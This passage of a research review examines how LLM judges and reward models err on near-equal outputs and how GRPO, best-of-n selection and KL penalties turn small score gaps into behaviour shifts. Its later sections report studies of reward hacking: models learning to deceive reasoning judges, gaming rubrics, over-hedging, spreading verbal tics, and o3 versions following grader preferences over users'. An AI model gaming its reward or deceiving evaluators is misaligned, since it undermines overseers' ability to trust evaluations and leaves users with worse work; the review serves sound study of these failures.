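Landesberg doesn't report GPT-5's specificity, but the published counts imply that GPT-5 recognized at most about 40% of the pairs with equal labels as ties. The pointwise scores tied on about 4,190 of the 7,000 pairs. The labels differed on 3,662 of these, so they were equal on about 520. When GPT-5 compared responses directly, it called only about 270 ties in the whole set, and at least 77 of those were on pairs with different labels. That leaves fewer than 200 ties for the 520 or more pairs with equal labels.

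The pointwise format was not good at recognizing equal quality either. When GPT-5 gave two outputs the same score, they were labeled equally good only about one time in eight.

A study with human votes gives a lower figure for an older judge, GPT-4.1. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) used 5,103 comparisons from Search Arena, a branch of Chatbot Arena for models that can search the web. People called 20.5% of the pairs a tie and said both answers were bad in another 11.4%. GPT-4.1 could also call a tie, but did so in only 4.25% of cases.

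The published counts imply that GPT-4.1 recognized about 9% of human ties, counting "both bad" as a tie. People preferred one answer in 3,475 comparisons. GPT-4.1 chose the same answer in 2,298 of them (66%), chose the opposite one in 1,102, and called a tie in the remaining 75. It called about 217 ties in total, so about 142 were on the 1,628 pairs where people had not chosen a winner.

The 9% figure probably makes GPT-4.1 look worse than it is. Its prompt mentioned ties only for answers that cite the same sources and contain nearly identical information, and most people surely call ties in more cases than that. Two answers can also both be bad without being equally bad. And each human verdict was a single vote, so the same person might have voted differently on another day. Still, it is implausible that only 4.25% of the pairs were equal, since people called 18% of pairs ties even in the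 study of ChatGPT histories, where researchers had picked the pairs most likely to differ.

So pointwise judges give equal scores to many pairs that have a winner according to people or labels, and pairwise judges pick a winner in many pairs that are tied by the same standard. Most judge benchmarks contain only pairs with a designated winner, which favors the pairwise format.

### Why overall correlation flatters a judge

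Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores across a whole dataset. In Landesberg's main test, this correlation was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. A judge can detect which prompts tend to get better responses without being able to tell which response to a given prompt is best.

The published variance shares show how little the within-prompt ranking contributes. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The overall correlation is then

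r(between) × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r(within) × √(0.26 × 0.19)

where r(between) is the correlation of the prompt averages. With the within-prompt correlation of 0.27, the second term is only 0.06, so 0.41 of the 0.47 comes from differences between prompts. A judge that ranked the responses to each prompt at random could still score 0.41. One that ordered and spaced them perfectly would reach only 0.63.

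Landesberg repeated the test with five other judges on 500 prompts, and the overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt one each time. Recovery is the share of the possible improvement over random choice that a judge achieves when it picks the best of four responses:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
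| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-5 had in the main test, so one judge's weak result shouldn't be taken as a limit on all judges. Claude Sonnet 4 has a higher overall correlation than GPT-4.1-mini but a lower within-prompt correlation, which shows why the overall correlation is a poor way to choose a judge. Recovery was slightly better for Sonnet, though, so the within-prompt correlation isn't a perfect guide either.

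Easy comparisons can inflate the overall correlation even more. The dataset included one deliberately bad response per prompt, which Landesberg left out of the main test. Adding it raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling the good responses apart. In a pilot with 24 prompts, where all four candidates came from the same model, the overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was only 2.2%. The pilot is too small for a precise figure, and its labels came from GPT-5.2, but of these tests it most resembles how developers use best-of-n selection.

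Pairwise judging doesn't always fix this. It did worse than pointwise scoring in a stricter best-of-four test that counted the compute used for every comparison, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5.

### When a lead on a leaderboard is within judge error

A leaderboard combines verdicts over many prompts, so random errors partly cancel. Yagubyan estimates that re-judging a 100-question benchmark would change 13.6 verdicts and argues that this could reverse the order of systems up to 10 points apart. But the changes go in both directions, so at that rate the standard deviation of a system's win rate from one re-judging to the next would be at most about 3.4 percentage points. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro pilot, verdicts on individual prompts changed between runs, but the same system won overall in all ten.

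The usual standard error of a win rate already includes this noise, if the judge evaluates each prompt once and independently. Near an even split, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for 100 prompts, so a system has to win about 60% of the comparisons before its lead is statistically significant. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from an even split takes about 2,400 prompts, which is also the number of human votes needed for a single pair.

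Many published rankings make finer distinctions than this allows. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) ranked 39 models on German public-sector tasks and calculated a 95% interval for each score. In question answering, the intervals of neighboring models overlapped in 36 of 38 cases, and the top model's interval overlapped with those of 15 others. Two models tested on the same questions can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap, so some of the differences may be real, but the exact ranks are not well established.

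Dalerci and colleagues also measured the judge's own error by having GPT-4o mini score 200 responses per task ten times at temperature 0. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, depending on the metric. Neighboring models were only about 0.006 to 0.009 apart on average, so noise from the judge alone could reverse the order of many of them.

When three judges from different companies scored the same responses, their scores varied two to four times as much as one judge's did across repeated runs. On faithfulness, which measures whether an answer sticks to its source, Mistral-Large-3 averaged 0.898 and GPT-4o mini averaged 0.823. GPT-4o mini was stricter because it required the source to state a causal link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted reasonable inferences.

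If one judge scores every system, a constant difference in strictness cancels out. But the three judges also ranked the responses differently, and their rankings correlated at only 0.43 to 0.68 on average. These differences can favor one system over another, and adding more prompts won't remove them. A lead on a leaderboard is within judge error if it is smaller than the uncertainty over prompts and repeated runs, or disappears when another competent judge scores the same outputs.

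## How does optimization turn a tiny score gap into a change in behavior?

Best-of-n selection and training act on score gaps, while a leaderboard only reports them. Selection picks the highest-scoring output for each prompt and doesn't change the model. Training updates the model after every batch, so the effects of a small preference can build up.

### What selection gains

Suppose the quality of a model's responses to one prompt has a standard deviation of q, and the scorer adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of e. If both are normally distributed, choosing the highest-scoring of n responses gains, on average,

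score: m · √(q² + e²)

quality: m · q² / √(q² + e²)

Here m is the average highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. The gain in quality divided by the gain in score is q² / (q² + e²), which is the scorer's reliability on those responses.

With q = 0.5 and e = 1, the reliability is 0.2. The highest-scoring of 16 responses then scores 1.97 points above average, but its quality is only 0.39 points above average. Choosing by true quality would have gained 0.88 points. If all 16 responses are equally good, the highest-scoring one still scores 1.77 points above average, entirely because of error.

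Choosing among equally good responses does the user no harm. But if the scorer favors some feature, that feature will be more common among the winners than among the model's responses in general. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the change in how often it appears when a scorer picks from N responses:

N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The value g is 1 for a response with the feature and 0 for one without, and U is the share of the model's responses that score no higher than that response. So U^(N−1) is the chance that none of the other N−1 responses scores higher, and the feature becomes more common if responses that have it are more likely to be selected.

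A slight preference in the scorer changes behavior only a little in one round of selection, but repeated rounds can make the change large. Suppose half of a model's responses end with a question, and a response that does so outscores one that doesn't 52% of the time. If the scores are normally distributed, about 53% of the winners in best-of-16 selection will end with a question, a change few users would notice. But if a developer trained the model to imitate the winners and repeated the process, the odds of a closing question would rise by about 13% per round. After 20 rounds, more than 90% of responses would end with one if the scorer's preference and the spread of scores stayed the same.

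Shapira and colleagues tested whether the average score gap predicts the direction of such a change. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n selection agreed with the user more often as n grew, and on the others it agreed less often. The researchers had measured the gaps on responses from a different model, so they were testing the prediction on new responses. Agreeing with a false belief is worse than correcting it, but the formula doesn't include quality, so a harmless feature would spread in the same way.

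### How GRPO magnifies small gaps

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and a larger advantage gives a stronger push. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores:

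| Scores in the group | Distance from the mean | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 7.00, 7.01, 7.02, 7.03 | −0.015, −0.005, 0.005, 0.015 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 7.000, 7.000, 7.000, 7.001 | −0.00025 (three times), 0.00075 | −0.58 (three times), 1.73 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0 | 0 |

A near-tie affects the model as much as a large difference does, and only an exact tie has no effect. Reward models almost never produce exact ties, so equally good responses will nearly always push the model one way or the other. This will happen less often with an LLM judge that scores on a coarse scale, because it gives more exact ties. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two responses per group, dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps only the sign of the gap.

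*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation can completely cancel a developer's attempt to keep a reward small. In the experiment, AI agents were trained on household tasks in a text-based simulation. They earned 10 points for completing a task and a small extra reward, with a weight of 0.1, for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the attempts differed almost only in the extra reward, and the division scaled those small differences up to the usual size. Reducing the weight to 0.03 or 0.01 made no difference, because the weight affects the distance from the mean and the standard deviation equally. The success rate fell to 1% or less in all three runs. Removing only the division restored it to the level of training without the extra reward.

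### Images that drifted as their scores rose

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute visible damage to images to the same mechanism. They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with GRPO, using eight images per prompt and several reward models. Images for the same prompt looked alike and received nearly equal scores. With the reward model UnifiedReward, the images became unnaturally dark as their scores rose. With HPSv2, they became oversaturated, and quality collapsed around step 160.

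Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage" because the scores are so close together that dividing by their standard deviation turns trivial gaps into large advantages. As evidence, they note that HPSv2's scores were closer together than UnifiedReward's, and that images optimized for HPSv2 deteriorated sooner.

The division explains why the push was strong, but not why the images became darker. If the small gaps had been pure noise, some images would have become darker and others lighter. A steady drift toward darker images requires a reward model that tends to score them higher, even if only slightly. Wang and colleagues also say that the division amplifies such biases.

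They didn't run the most direct test, which would be to repeat the training without dividing by the standard deviation. Their own method replaces each image's score with the share of the group that it beats. This greatly reduced the dark drift, even when they computed the shares from UnifiedReward's scores. But the method still divides by the standard deviation, and it would give scores of 7.00, 7.01, 7.02 and 7.03 the same four advantages as before. So magnifying near-ties can't be the whole explanation for the drift.

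Automatic scorers may also miss this kind of damage. Training on HPSv2 lowered the generator's score from 61.3 to 58.8 on a benchmark of how well images match their prompts. Yet three image-quality scorers that were not used in training all rated the trained generator's images slightly higher than the original model's. Either these scorers share some of HPSv2's preferences, or the images they rated came from before the collapse.

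### Training without the division

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, did remove the division, in a study of text. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with scores from a conventional reward model. In two variants, they multiplied the score by a measure of how much a response differed from the others in its group, either in wording or in meaning. GPT-4o judged quality:

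| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate, creative writing | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7% → 52.6% | 61.1% → 68.1% | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × different wording | 48.5% → 53.8% | 65.3% → 71.9% | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.6% → 55.2% | 69.7% → 68.8% | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Each cell shows the result with the division, then without it. Quality and diversity both improved in eight of the nine comparisons, and the one decline, of 0.9 points, was well within the margin of error. But the model had given 5.28 distinct answers before training. With the plain quality reward, removing the division recovered only a small part of the lost variety, so most of the loss had another cause.

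Li and colleagues explain the improvement by writing each score as true quality plus noise. After the division, every group's advantages have the same overall size. If the responses in a group are equally good, its advantages are entirely noise, yet the group influences the model as much as one with large differences in quality. Without the division, the group with scores from 1 to 4 would have 100 times the influence of the group with scores from 7.00 to 7.03. Removing the division doesn't make the ranking within each group more reliable, but it reduces the influence of groups with little real variation.

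*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a minimum for the random error in a model's update on each prompt. For a given amount of noise in the rewards, this minimum is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards, so halving the variance doubles the minimum.

The division can also change behavior that accuracy doesn't measure. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to forecast events and rewarded it based on the probabilities it gave. With the division, the probabilities became too extreme, although the model picked the right outcome about as often as before.

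### Which errors cancel and which accumulate

Whether training makes a response more or less likely depends on the sign of its advantage. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that a small change to a reward model's final layer can reverse that sign. The smallest change that would do so is

|advantage| / distance from the group's average

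where the distance is between the reward model's internal representation of the response and the average for the group. They use a variant, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Near-ties are therefore fragile even without the division, though they push the model less.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often random error leaves the sign correct. For a response whose quality is one standard deviation from the mean of a group of G responses, the probability is

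Φ( (q / e) / √(1 − 1/G) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. With q = 0.5, e = 1 and eight responses, this is 70%, so training pushes a clearly better response in the wrong direction three times in ten. If the differences in quality are instead twice as large as the errors, the sign is correct 98% of the time.

Independent errors of this kind mostly slow training down. They are as likely to favor closing questions as to penalize them, so they largely cancel over many prompts. Over N comparisons, the accumulated random error typically grows in proportion to √N, while the accumulated effect of a consistent preference grows in proportion to N.

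If a scorer gives the response with a closing question the higher score 52% of the time, that response's average lead is only 0.05 standard deviations of the score gap. After 400 comparisons, the accumulated lead equals the typical accumulated random error. After about 1,500, or (1.96 / 0.05)², it is 1.96 times the typical error, the usual threshold for statistical significance. After 15,000, it is six times.

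Training reaches this many comparisons quickly. Li and colleagues used 32 prompts per step with eight responses each, which makes 128 separate pairs. If half of the responses to each prompt ended with a question, 12 steps would supply about 1,500 comparisons between responses with and without one. A rarer feature would need more steps. A developer who read 100 of the pairs would have little chance of noticing the preference, but training would already be shifting the model toward it.

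Whether a conventional reward model's error cancels out depends partly on whether the same response comes up again. A model may produce a short answer such as "Novak Djokovic" thousands of times, and the error then repeats and accumulates like a general bias. Long responses rarely recur word for word, so an error tends to cancel out if it is tied to one exact wording, but not if it is tied to a feature that many responses share.

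Zheng and colleagues found repeatable errors in a recent LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote 55 versions of each of 60 group travel plans, changing the order or wording but not the plan itself. At temperature 0, the judge gave identical text the same score every time, but its scores for different versions of the same plan had a standard deviation of up to 1.3 points. If some ways of presenting a plan consistently score higher, training can teach a model to use them. The researchers assumed that people would rate all the versions equally and didn't test this with raters.

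### How much the KL penalty restrains a small gap

The KL penalty discourages a model from moving far from its starting point. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out where perfect training would end up. For any two responses,

new odds = old odds × exp(score gap / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Equal scores leave the odds unchanged. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put typical values of λ between 0.01 and 0.1. If the starting model produces two responses equally often, the higher-scoring one ends up with these shares:

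| Score gap | Human preference it predicts | Final share at λ = 0.1 | Final share at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 52.5% | 73% |
| 0.08 | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 0.20 | 55% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 1.39 | 80% | 99.9999% | Almost 100% |

The scores of the two replies about a running routine typically differ by about 0.2. With that gap, a model trained perfectly at λ = 0.1 would choose one reply over the other 88% of the time, and which one it chose would depend on the reward model. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms. Even if people have no strong preference between them, a trained model could end up using one almost exclusively.

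Some developers use an even weaker penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at λ = 0.001, a score gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring response more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. Real training stops well short of such ratios, but a penalty that weak provides almost no protection.

GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation within each group, which weakens the penalty further when the scores are close. The standard deviation of 7.00, 7.01, 7.02 and 7.03 is roughly 0.011. Dividing by it has about the same effect on the formula as multiplying λ by 0.011, so a λ of 0.1 acts like one of about 0.001.

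The penalty gives more protection against responses that the starting model rarely produces. A response that starts out 100 times less likely than another must score 4.6 × λ higher to become equally likely, which is 0.46 at λ = 0.1. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty opposes the pressure toward a few outcomes but doesn't remove it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) add in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution.

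Clipping, another standard safeguard, limits how much a model gains from changing a response's probability in a single update. It doesn't change which responses the scorer prefers, and small changes can still add up over many updates. If each update raised the odds of a feature appearing by 20%, 26 updates would raise them more than 100-fold. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that clipping never takes effect if the updates are small enough.

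### When real differences dominate

Magnifying score gaps does little harm when the gaps mostly reflect quality. In Li and colleagues' math experiments, a program marked each answer right or wrong, and no longer dividing by the standard deviation made little difference. Rewards of 0 and 1 also limit how much the division can magnify a gap. In a group of eight answers with at least one right and one wrong, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5, so the strongest magnification is only about 1.5 times the weakest.

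*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) contrasts this with rewards that average many people's opinions. The task was to recommend items, and the reward was the share of people who had named an item. If one response in a group matches an item that only one of 40 people named, and the others match nothing, the division gives that response the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. One run with this reward broke down after about 850 steps. But when the researchers controlled the length of the lists, a 2-billion-parameter model trained successfully, and the division improved its results. They describe the 40-fold magnification as a worst case.

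Training also can't reinforce a feature unless some of the model's responses have it and others don't. Shapira and colleagues show that, for a given difference in how strongly training favors responses with and without the feature, the change in the feature's frequency is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of responses that have it. This is 0.25 when half of them do and about 0.01 when one in 100 does. A slight preference therefore changes a model's behavior fastest when its responses were split about evenly, as they are for many choices between equally good responses.

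## What have optimization experiments found?

Training a model to raise a score can make its outputs worse, or it can push the model toward one of several equally good kinds of output. Most experiments have studied the first effect by looking for overoptimization, which is optimization past the point where quality stops rising with the score. Nearly all of them measure quality with another model instead of asking people.

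### Early results

The clearest and oldest human evidence comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, in which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. They optimized several models against one reward model with different KL penalties, so that some stayed close to the starting model and others moved far away. Labelers then compared each model's summaries with those written by the posts' authors.

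Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, people liked them less and less, although the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually, predicted and actual preferences were negatively correlated.

Optimization still helped if it stopped early enough. People preferred the largest final model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, even after an adjustment for length. But its reward model was biased toward long summaries. When labelers edited a summary to make it better and shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

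Collecting human votes at many levels of optimization is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as true quality. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

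The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves that fit best were

best-of-n selection: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

R is the gain in gold score, α reflects how much optimization helps, and β reflects how quickly the benefit declines. R peaks at d = α / (2β) for selection and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. In selection, d depends only on the number of candidates and is about 1.4 for 16, 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the selection formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

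The gold score peaked higher when the proxy reward model was larger or trained on more data. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, because the gold score depended only on how far the language model had moved from its starting point. Larger language models gained less from optimization because they started out better, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance as those of smaller models.

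Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to features that accompany quality in the training data but not in heavily optimized responses. For example, longer answers might usually be better in the training data, but a heavily optimized model might write answers that are far too long. Random error alone can't explain the fall. If errors are independent and normally distributed, the gain in quality equals the gain in score multiplied by the scorer's reliability, which is never negative, so true quality would keep rising, only more slowly than the proxy score.

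This design can't show what happens among responses that people find equally good. The response that the gold model scored higher always counted as better, however small the gap, even if a reader would call the two equal. The researchers name the mismatch between the gold model's labels and what people want as the main limitation of their work.

### More data, other methods

The reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts and found that this curve had half the error of a quadratic one. Correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

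Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the original experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how much more preference data helps. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and had each proxy choose the best of up to 8,192 responses. The highest gold score that a proxy reached grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. That is very slow growth. In their theory, the gain can't exceed

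σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. Once K is larger than the second term, the data can't support further gains. If every response were relevant to every prompt (p = 1), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit set by the data by only 37%.

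The researchers also tried noisy labels, sampled from the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for the gold scores. About a third of these labels (33.6%) contradicted the gold ranking, so the output with the higher gold score had, on average, about a 66% chance of being labeled the better one. The slow growth had much the same shape with noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

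### Judges that a model learned to deceive

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that LLM judges can lead to overoptimization too. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, which ran from 0 to 9, and then trained language models against those judges. To get finer distinctions, they replaced each whole-number score with an average of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, which also removes nearly all exact ties.

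Some of the judges gave a score without reasoning first. Every language model trained with one of these judges severely overoptimized. Most reached the top score from their own judge while their gold scores fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and neither a KL penalty nor detailed grading criteria prevented it.

Instead of doing what users asked, a model learned to deceive judges that reasoned before scoring. These judges had seemed much better because the gold scores rose as well, but the researchers discovered the deception when they read the outputs. The same outputs also misled GPT-4.1 on the benchmark Arena-Hard, where this 8-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in creative writing.

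A rising gold score is therefore weak evidence that outputs are improving when the gold standard is a model. Measuring agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set didn't reveal the problem either. The reasoning judge that these outputs were optimized against scored 85.9 out of 100 for agreement, close to the largest direct judge's 87.8.

### Rubrics

Many developers now use rubrics, lists of criteria that an LLM judge checks one by one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 25 steps, they had three stronger judges check the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit. The share of this new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed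 between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The most common mistake was accepting a response that met only one part of a criterion with several parts.

A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves out something important. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), even when the stronger judge was used in training, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that reward a response for including something, and a longer answer with more claims can meet more of these. The judges without the rubric rated the trained model's answers as less correct and less concise.

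In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked scores during training, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. On a medical benchmark, both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On a science benchmark, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

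If GPT-4o-mini were too generous by a fixed amount, the two curves would have stayed parallel. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the gold judge's errors might have changed as the outputs changed. The errors of the judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study might also have changed, although those judges agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another.

### Rewarding hedging between equally correct answers

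Viswanathan and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on differences between equal outputs. They took instructions whose fulfillment a program can check and sampled responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They sorted the responses by whether they followed the instruction and by whether their language was confident or hedged:

| | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction | A | C |
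| Fails the instruction | B | D |

Hedged responses used words such as "possibly" and "maybe" and avoided words such as "very" and "absolutely". Most of the training pairs had one response that followed the instruction and one that didn't, and the one that followed it won. The rest had two equally correct responses, only one of them hedged, and the hedged one won. These hedging pairs made up 10% of one dataset and 20% of another. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset and then trained Llama against each reward model with GRPO.

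Task success rose at first and then fell as training continued. With 20% hedging pairs, the model used hedging words much more often and its task success fell. With 10%, task success still fell, but the model did not obviously overuse hedging.

One prompt was a riddle, which the model answered with "a casino." After 32 steps with the 20% reward model, its answer became most likely a casino, but possibly a nightclub or a bar. After 112 steps, it added "possibly" to sentence after sentence.

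The researchers then repeated the training with discretized rewards. They used the same reward models, but grouped scores that were too close to distinguish reliably and gave every response in a group the same whole-number reward. The model still learned to hedge, but much less than before, and it remained as successful at the task. Its answer to the riddle was "I am a Casino" at step 64 and was identical at step 112.

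A simpler fix, clipping the most extreme 20% of scores, worked well when 10% of the pairs were hedging pairs but failed badly when 20% were. The researchers suspect that clipping removed the reward for correctness when the reward for hedging was stronger.

The design of the pairs helps explain why such a small share of them had so much influence. No pair matched a confident success with a hedged failure (A with D), or a confident failure with a hedged success (B with C). Suppose the reward model adds a points for following the instruction and b points for hedging. Any positive values of a and b rank every training pair correctly, even if b is larger than a. The model can therefore learn from these pairs that both features are good, but not how much weight to give hedging relative to following the instruction.

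The experiment therefore tests a consistent preference that appears in a minority of the data, and the resulting score gap may not be tiny. It also treats two responses as equal if the program gives them the same result. The researchers didn't ask readers whether they liked the hedged and confident versions equally, and many people would probably prefer a confident correct answer. The results come from three runs per condition with one language model and one training algorithm.

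Within those limits, the experiment shows how optimizing a reward that scores equally good answers differently can lower their quality. Adding one "possibly" may make no difference to a reader, but hedging continued to raise the reward long after the answers had become worse.

The same study also trained Llama with four public reward models and no planted bias. Before training, Llama's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 47.2%. With the unmodified scores and the weaker of two KL penalties, it rose to 50.1% with Skywork V2, fell to 39.5% with GRM, and averaged 19.1% with ArmoRM, whose runs varied enormously. In some runs the model answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. Nothing links these failures specifically to score gaps between equally good responses.

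### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that some users complained ChatGPT was too familiar in conversation after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. When OpenAI checked for verbal habits, it found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't look alarming at the time. The words appeared in metaphors, and a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming.

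The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to a personality setting called "Nerdy". Responses with this setting made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so the word was about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it. The setting's instructions asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference.

OpenAI compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with those words higher. OpenAI doesn't report how large the score gaps were.

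The habit also spread beyond the personality that was rewarded. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI suggests that reusing the model's outputs as examples for later training created a feedback loop that contributed to the spread. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other verbal tics.

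OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored goblins, and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it used the words even more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never had the Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the words.

This is probably the best real example of optimization exploiting a difference that hardly matters in any single output. The gradual growth also fits the earlier calculation, in which a rare feature spreads slowly at first. But the evidence is OpenAI's account of its own investigation, not a controlled experiment. OpenAI didn't train a second model without the suspect reward, and it reports no human votes on matched answers with and without a goblin.

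The harm also came from repetition, which comparing two answers doesn't measure. A rater might correctly call an answer with a goblin and one without equally good, but still find the model annoying after seeing its tenth goblin that week.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model might also adopt a preference because it has inferred what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python code, and users or developers who preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

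The difference between the two copies' coding styles shows whose preference the model follows. Later versions followed the grader's preferences more, but the balance between following users' and developers' preferences changed little. In a separate test, the latest version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

Either coding style is usually acceptable, so this is partly a study of choices between equally good outputs. The results suggest that a model late in training may act on a small bias in its reward if it learns of it. They don't show that o3 had discovered any such bias in its real reward, because the researchers planted the beliefs about the grader.

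### Equal outputs and worse outputs

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as a shift toward outputs that get a high score while true quality falls. By that definition, moving from one answer to an equally good one isn't reward hacking. But the same biased reward can cause both kinds of shift, and a harmless shift can become harmful if it continues.

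Most of the evidence concerns ordinary reward hacking. People found the overoptimized summaries worse, and the outputs that deceived judges did not do what users had asked. In the rubric studies, stronger judges rejected many of the claimed improvements. These results establish that optimization exploits scoring errors, but not how often it exploits score differences between outputs that people find equally good.

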